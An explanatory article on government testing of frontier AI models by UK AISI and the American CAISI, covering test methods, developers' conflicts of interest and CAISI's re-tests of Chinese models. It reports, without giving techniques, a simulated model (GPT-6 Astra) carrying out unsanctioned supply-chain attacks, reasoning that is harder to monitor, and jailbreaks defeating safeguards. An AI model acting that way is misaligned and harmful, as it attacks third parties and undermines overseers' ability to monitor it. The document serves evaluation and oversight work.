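# Government evaluations of frontier AI: what they add to developers' claims, and the limits of access and test conditions

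## What is a government evaluation of a frontier AI model?

In a government evaluation of a frontier AI model, a publicly funded body tests what one of the most capable AI systems can do or observes how it behaves. Two bodies have produced most of the published work. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a British government department. Its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither sells models or testing services. Both focus on abilities that affect national security and public safety, above all computer hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Companies give them access under voluntary agreements.

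### The vocabulary of a test

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026, are examples. There is no agreed threshold, and a model that qualifies now may no longer qualify a few months later. The US government plans to set a threshold using a secret benchmark. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will test new models on the benchmark and inform developers "as appropriate" when one qualifies.

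The *developer* is the company that builds and sells the model. A *developer-reported result* is a score or capability claim that the developer publishes about its own model. For example, if a developer announces that its new model solves 80% of the problems in a programming test, and nobody outside the company has run the test on the model, the 80% is a developer-reported result. Many such figures appear in a *system card*, a document describing how the developer tested a model, what it found and what precautions it took. Anthropic publishes one with each major Claude release.

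A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when someone is trying to make it succeed. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step attacks and on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. It found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks.

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a simulated network, it needs a *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches the limit on how much text it can process. *Elicitation* is the broader term for everything an evaluator does to get the best performance from a model. An evaluator who tries several prompts, supplies a working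 terminal and allows fifty attempts does much more elicitation than one who only asks a question and accepts the first answer.

The *token budget* caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so a budget of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, including everything the tools send back. An attempt that hits the cap before solving the task counts as a failure. UK AISI has found that raising these caps changes the capability it measures. A score is therefore best read as a *lower bound* on what the model can do, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might show that it can do more.

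*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. A commercial chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If clever wording gets the model to answer, a separate filter may still cut the answer off.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

In a case like that one, safeguards make the underlying knowledge harder to reach but do not remove it, so evaluators test them separately. In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as the attacker. UK AISI has built an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's protections across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. It has also tested another kind of safeguard, the removal of hazardous material from a model's training data. This worked in open-weight protein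 models with little harm to their other abilities, but it might not survive further training by a determined user.

Behaviour tests check whether a model takes actions that nobody asked for or authorised. The evaluator sets a task and leaves the model some freedom in how to do it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through the software or services it relies on.

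Readers can easily mistake one kind of result for another. A model that refuses every hacking request will score zero on a hacking test however skilled it is, so capability testers need to prevent refusals. In behaviour tests, a lack of skill can look like good behaviour, because a model that cannot carry out a supply-chain attack will never carry out an unsanctioned one. A rise in bad behaviour from one model to the next may therefore partly reflect greater competence.

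Capability is the main concern here because developers' headline claims are mostly about it. The importance of the other tests also depends on capability, since a weak safeguard does little harm if the model has no dangerous skills.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators need the developer's consent to test most frontier models before release, because most are closed, meaning that the developer keeps them on its own servers. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release evaluations and other research, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*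 reported in September that the text was still not public.

An evaluator needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer puts the model's files online for anyone to download. But the test usually comes after the release, when it can no longer affect the decision to publish. For example, CAISI assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

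With a closed model, the developer next supplies a particular version, often a *checkpoint*, which is a copy saved at one point in the model's development. UK AISI's 2025 alignment tests, for instance, covered two Claude models and what the institute called a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5. Developers may keep training and adjusting a model after handing over a checkpoint, so the tested version can differ from the released one.

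Then the staff choose tasks and settings. The format that takes the least effort is a long list of questions with automatic scoring, which UK AISI was using by 2024 for quick assessments. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks, are among the most demanding. UK AISI has tested how far seven language models could carry an extended attack on two ranges of its own design. For every task, the staff must also decide which scaffold the model gets, how large its token budget is, how many attempts it may make and whether it can reach the internet. UK AISI runs much of this testing through Inspect, a framework that it released as open-source software in April 2024, so outsiders can use the same framework even when they cannot see the tasks.

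Evaluators then run the model on each task repeatedly and report the share of attempts that succeed, because a model given the same task twice may solve it once and fail once. The precision of that share depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 6 of 10 independent attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use for comparing two models. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 69%. Long agent runs take time and money, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

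A hundred attempts at one task give a good estimate of a model's skill at that task, but trying a hundred different tasks once each gives a better picture of its skill across the whole field. NIST argues in published guidance that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results, which forces them to decide which kind of skill they are estimating.

Scoring is simple when the goal is to find a hidden string of text, because a program can check for it. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade open-ended answers, and somebody then has to check its grading.

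A score also leaves out how the model got there, so evaluators read transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story of November 2026. The agent can pass a final check on the booking and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who looks at every step will notice. A run can also fail because a tool broke, in which case the score understates what the model can do. Reading every transcript by hand is impractical when a test produces thousands. UK AISI has released software, Transect, that helps evaluators decide which parts to examine closely and check their interpretations against the transcripts.

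The evaluator then shares its findings with the developer, who may spot an error in the test's set-up or, before release, fix a weak safeguard that the test exposed. The evaluator also reports the results to officials. UK AISI says its tasks include informing policymakers and sharing findings with allies.

Publication is the last step, and evaluators publish only part of their work. They have reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they may also withhold material for other reasons. La Nación reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. NIST does list guidance from the centre, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But the centre seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models, which outsiders need to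 check developers' claims.

### The institutions and the first joint tests

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and cannot block the release of a model. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

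The Biden administration created an American AI Safety Institute in the same year. By February 2024, the British institute had begun testing models before their public release (pre-deployment testing). In April, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share access to them. In May, the British institute published results on leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on their safeguards.

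The first published pre-deployment evaluations of named models were joint ones. On 19 November 2024 the institutes reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and had also tried to break its safeguards. Their report on OpenAI's o1, published on 18 December, covered the same three areas but not safeguards. Both reports compared the new model with others already on the market, which makes the results easier to interpret, since few people know what a given percentage on a hacking test means. The evaluations were "pre-deployment" in that the institutes had access to the models before release, but the results were published afterwards. Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, and OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December.

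The American institute has changed its name twice since then. According to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become CAISI. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI.

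The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that President Trump had directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name appeared in a UK AISI post and a Reuters report published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, by 12 October, so the renaming almost certainly happened in the two weeks between those dates. It did not create a second agency, and "SI" in the centre's documents means what "AI" meant before. Nearly all of the centre's published model assessments carry the name CAISI, so that name is still more useful for referring to them.

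NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a current mandate for the centre that is broader than testing. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against what NIST calls burdensome regulation by other governments. UK AISI's mission includes nothing like that last duty. According to La Nación, the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

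The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and, unlike UK AISI and CAISI, has a legal power to demand information and to evaluate models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links these bodies with their counterparts in other countries. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and works mainly on evaluation methods. In 2025, members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. They have since published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

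## Why does it matter who ran the test?

Much of what the public first learns about a new model's abilities comes from the company selling it. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), developers report most frontier scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), and independent checks follow weeks to months after release. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

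### How an interest shapes an honest result

A developer can publish only accurate numbers and still give readers too high an opinion of its model, because whoever runs the tests chooses which ones to run, what settings to use, which rival models to compare against, when to stop, and what to publish.

There is no standard set of benchmarks that every developer must report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes organisations publishing results from the tests that show their models' strengths. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and did not publish the score.

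It is unclear how much this inflates the overall record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, first from benchmarks that at least one frontier developer had publicly reported and then from benchmarks that none had. If developers were training towards certain tests or picking out favourable ones, the first estimate should be higher. The paper found no statistically significant evidence that it was. But it counts a benchmark as reported if a single developer has reported it once, so the comparison would easily miss a company that leaves out only the tests on which its own model does badly.

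Settings can make a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports results for two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the one using OpenAI's features.

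The results table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are accurate, but the row exaggerates the gain because the models were tested under different conditions. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with two changed settings, while Sol ran on the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

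A developer comparing its model with other companies' models can run the rival models itself, but may put less effort into getting good performance from them, or it can copy the scores the rivals published, which may come from different settings. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only 8 re-ran the comparison models under one set-up. Re-running the models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers whose authors claimed that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than conventional numerical methods. In 60 of them, the authors had underreported how well the conventional methods did. Developers of language models face the same temptation to understate how well the alternatives perform.

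A developer that keeps testing until it likes the result will tend to publish a score that is too high, because scores vary from run to run and from one version of a model to the next. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, had let a few companies test many variants privately and withhold the scores they disliked. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 6 points too high through luck alone. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were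 fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

This kind of selection is often hard to tell from ordinary untidiness. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reported that five figures in OpenAI's Astra post changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that the checkpoint, scaffold and grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch.

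A full record of the runs would settle such disputes, but developers seldom publish one. Reuel and her colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length, while the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of them. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. These differences don't show who was right, and some will be due to chance.

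### Interests that push the other way

High scores help a developer win customers and investors, so the usual worry is that developers will overstate their results. But a high score on a test for a dangerous ability may also oblige the company, under its own safety policy, to add safeguards or delay a launch. A company that wants to avoid this can put less effort into elicitation. If its testers stop after a few prompts and a basic scaffold, they can truthfully report that they did not find the ability.

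Developers' safety policies leave them room to decide that a test result crosses no threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many thresholds depended on undefined words such as "severe", most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own policy, which gives developers another reason to prefer finding that no threshold has been crossed. None of this is evidence that a particular company has understated a result, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure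 inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet launch dates.

A claim that damages the developer's interests is stronger evidence than one that serves them, because the developer has little reason to make it unless it is true. This makes it easy to believe OpenAI's report that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The same is true of its report that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

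OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability under the company's own safety policy, and this claim is harder to interpret. It brought restrictions on the model and extra costs, but it also let OpenAI present the model to security customers and investors as exceptionally powerful. It isn't obvious whether OpenAI had a stronger interest in avoiding the restrictions and costs or in promoting the model.

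### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this reasoning. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. The odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The developer profits from a reputation for building capable models. It would announce the ability with probability 0.95 if the model had it. If the model did not, the developer would still announce it with probability 0.5, because it can choose favourable tests and settings. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9. The announcement therefore raises the odds to about 0.81, which is a probability of about 45%.

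If an outside tester reports the ability with probability 0.8 when it is real and 0.05 when it is not, a report is 16 times as likely if it is real. That report raises the odds to about 6.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 87% that the ability is real.

| Evidence | Probability if the model has the ability | Probability if it does not | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
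| Developer announces the ability | 0.95 | 0.50 | about 45% |
| Outside test finds it | 0.80 | 0.05 | about 87% |
| Outside test does not find it | 0.20 | 0.95 | about 8% |
| Outside test with weak elicitation does not find it | 0.60 | 0.95 | about 21% |

In this example, the outsider misses a real ability 20% of the time, while the developer misses or fails to announce one only 5% of the time. The outsider's positive result is still worth more because the outsider so rarely reports an ability that isn't there. If the developer's false announcements fell from 50% to 10%, its announcement would raise the belief that the ability is real to about 80%, nearly as high as the outside test does. A developer could gain roughly that much credibility from a long record of claims that others have confirmed.

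The last two rows cover negative results. A good outside test that finds nothing is reassuring. But independence doesn't fix poor elicitation, so a weak outside test that misses the ability 60% of the time leaves the belief at 21%, not far below where it started.

The developer's silence is also informative. The developer would stay silent with probability 0.05 if the model had the ability and 0.5 if it did not, so silence lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 4%. If the developer instead wants to avoid a safety threshold, a denial is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, while an admission is strong evidence that the model has it.

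### Four kinds of tester

The developer knows the most about the model and has the largest stake in the test result. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which outsiders are more credible than companies because they have no conflict of interest, but often lack the companies' inside access.

A *contractor* that the developer chooses or pays brings skills and some independence from the developer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Irregular worked with OpenAI and that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. Irregular publishes under its own name, so its reputation would suffer if others showed its results to be wrong. But it thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", and it does not disclose in the post whether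 OpenAI paid for the work. A firm in this position has a reason to please its client even when nobody asks it to change a result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers.

*Non-profit evaluators* can remove much of the financial conflict. METR, which measures what AI agents can do and reviews developers' risk assessments, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, and it cannot take donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept access to models from developers, along with free tokens to run them. A company that disliked METR's findings could presumably provide less of both, so METR still has some reason to stay on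 good terms with developers.

*Government bodies* such as UK AISI and CAISI have no products to sell or clients to keep, although they have other interests, such as how domestic companies compare with foreign ones. They can also run the same tests on models from rival developers. A company can test a competitor's public product, but the competitor is unlikely to share an unreleased version or one with its safeguards switched off. A government body that has agreements with several companies may get both, and it can run the same tests on open-weight models, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. This avoids many of the problems with comparison models.

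Governments also add security expertise. Their staff can include people with clearance to know how hostile states conduct cyber operations or what has held back past weapons programmes, which few private testers can match. Some of that work happens outside the bodies that publish results, as with the National Security Agency's secret benchmark. Secrecy keeps a test from leaking into training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is any good.

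There is some practical evidence that these outside tests are useful. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. They still argue against relying on governments alone, because governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and speed. They propose a system of private auditors.

### When the developer's result is the better evidence

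Developers know how their models work best because they trained them, and they usually have more computing power and more time with the model than any outsider. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly on the benchmark's puzzle games. OpenAI's staff found that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had trained the model to keep its reasoning and to summarise long histories. When its staff restored both features, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

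OpenAI stood to gain from the higher figure, but it was right that the official set-up had hidden much of what its model could do. Others could check the claim because OpenAI explained the mechanism and the features were available to any paying user. When Astra arrived, ARC Prize ran the OpenAI-style scaffold itself and got the 99.9% result. It now publishes both kinds of result, because the standard scaffold is better for comparing models on equal terms and the developer's is better for finding out how much one model can do.

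Outside testers can easily underestimate a model's dangerous abilities. Tests of Astra by the contractor Irregular produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and one browser flaw, found with the browser's main protective barrier switched off. OpenAI reported that, in expert-led assessments, Astra could run its own code in hardened browsers. The targets may have differed, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But someone who read only Irregular's account would have underestimated the model.

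A developer's result is the better evidence when it shows that an ability exists and others can verify it. A working exploit or a correct proof is convincing whoever produced it, and an outsider's failure to reproduce it may only mean that the outsider was less skilled at eliciting the ability. The developer's word also counts for more when it goes against the company's interests, or when the question concerns facts that only the company holds. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' reports with outside studies on subjects such as bias and environmental impact. The outside studies were broader and more rigorous, but only the developers could speak with authority about where their training data came from or what their infrastructure cost.

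A developer's result is weakest when it is only a percentage on an internal test, or an assurance that a careful search found nothing dangerous. In both cases the reader has to trust choices by the developer that nobody else can see.

### When two testers agree

How much a second matching result adds depends on whether the two tests are independent. In the invented example, two independent outside tests that both found the ability would raise the belief from 30% to about 99%. If the second tester uses the same flawed tasks as the first, however, it might repeat a false positive 80% of the time and also confirm a true one 80% of the time. The second result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief would stay at the 87% reached after the first test.

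Testers can share graders and software as well as tasks. In November 2026, Business Standard reported a warning from Anthropic that language models used as graders may favour longer answers or models from the same company as the grader. Two organisations that use the same grader will tend to make the same mistakes. A fault in widely used testing software could mislead all its users in the same way.

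OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking skills show how much the choice of tasks can matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have encountered some of those flaws before, OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of the drop may be because the new tasks were harder. But an outside tester who re-ran the original benchmark would probably also have got 100%, without learning whether familiarity with old flaws had helped the model.

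## What happens when governments re-test developers' claims?

Government tests sometimes support developers' claims, as they did with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The best-documented case of a less flattering result is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late April 2026. CAISI wrote on 1 May that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

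CAISI inferred the "two months" from DeepSeek's benchmark scores. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and estimated a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differs from CAISI's result by two to five months, rather than six.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

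CAISI tested V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The results below are in per cent, and the last row combines them into a single score for each model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
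| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

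CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks on the basis of results.

Two of the nine benchmarks are *held-out*, meaning their questions are not public, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

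When an outsider reports a low score for an open-weight model, the developer can reply that the outsider installed it badly. To try to rule this out, CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, then checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. This makes a basic installation fault unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so matching DeepSeek's score doesn't show that the model was also working properly as an agent, using tools over many steps, as PortBench and the hacking challenges require.

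### How nine scores become eight months

CAISI combines the results with a method inspired by *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task gets a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The probability of success approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty and approaches 0 as it falls further below. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that help to estimate the abilities of older models.

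The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability and is the same for every task.

CAISI puts these abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be about 3^2.3, or 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5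 would succeed more than 99% of the time, and the difference would be hard to notice.

The factor of three is rounded. In later reports, CAISI describes 400 points as a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14 and leave the 93% unchanged. Each score also has a 28-point margin of error. If the two errors are independent, the difference could plausibly range from about 420 to 500 points, or a ratio between 10 and 16.

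CAISI turns the score into a lag by finding the American model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. The closest frontier match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification because it treats skill at mathematics and skill at hacking as the same thing. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but its overall score was about 200 points lower. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, objects to such figures in general because a single "distance" hides which capabilities are being compared.

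### Where the gap comes from

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on six of the nine benchmarks, all of them public. V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests and slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in public software projects. CAISI's own runs of these six tests support the picture that DeepSeek's figures gave.

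The other three benchmarks account for the eight months. The contrast is clearest in the software results, because both tests measure programming and CAISI ran them with the same scaffold. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro solved 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, they scored 44% and 78%.

This could mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test, or that the test's answers had leaked into the training data (*contamination*). But a harder test also spreads models further apart, even if none of them has seen either test's questions. The results for GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, help to separate these explanations. It scored 73% on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 41% on the held-out one, PortBench. If DeepSeek had gained much more from contamination than OpenAI, V4 Pro should have clearly beaten GPT-5.4 mini on the public test but not on the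 held-out one. Instead, V4 Pro led by one point on the public test and by three on the held-out one.

V4 Pro was 3 to 7 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, which might reflect some tuning or just mean that it is better at mathematics. It did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges from a public training platform. The results are good evidence that V4 Pro is weaker at hacking, abstract puzzles and long programming tasks than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested, but weak evidence that DeepSeek inflated its scores.

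### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

CAISI's first published evaluation of DeepSeek's models, from September 2025, covered safeguards and politics as much as ability. NIST reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American comparison models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

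In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. On the hacking benchmark Cybench it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. V4 Pro showed the same pattern five months later. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems a little ungenerous, since it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, against V3.1's 36.7%.

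In June 2026, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It judged the model's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

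The estimates of an eight-month gap in April and a six-month gap in June came from different sets of tests, so they don't show that the gap shrank. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been far behind, and add ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. On PortBench, the two Chinese models' scores were within the margin of error of each other.

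The GLM-5.2 report also provided information on several subjects that Z.ai had published nothing about, including hacking ability and safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building attacks and contained no malicious wording.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the downloadable files due by the end of the month. Early reactions were enthusiastic, but the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the leading closed models and would do better on benchmarks than in practice. The British and American institutes published the results of a joint test of its hacking ability on 23 July, before the files were due. *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, an article in Just Security, describes this as the British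 institute's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

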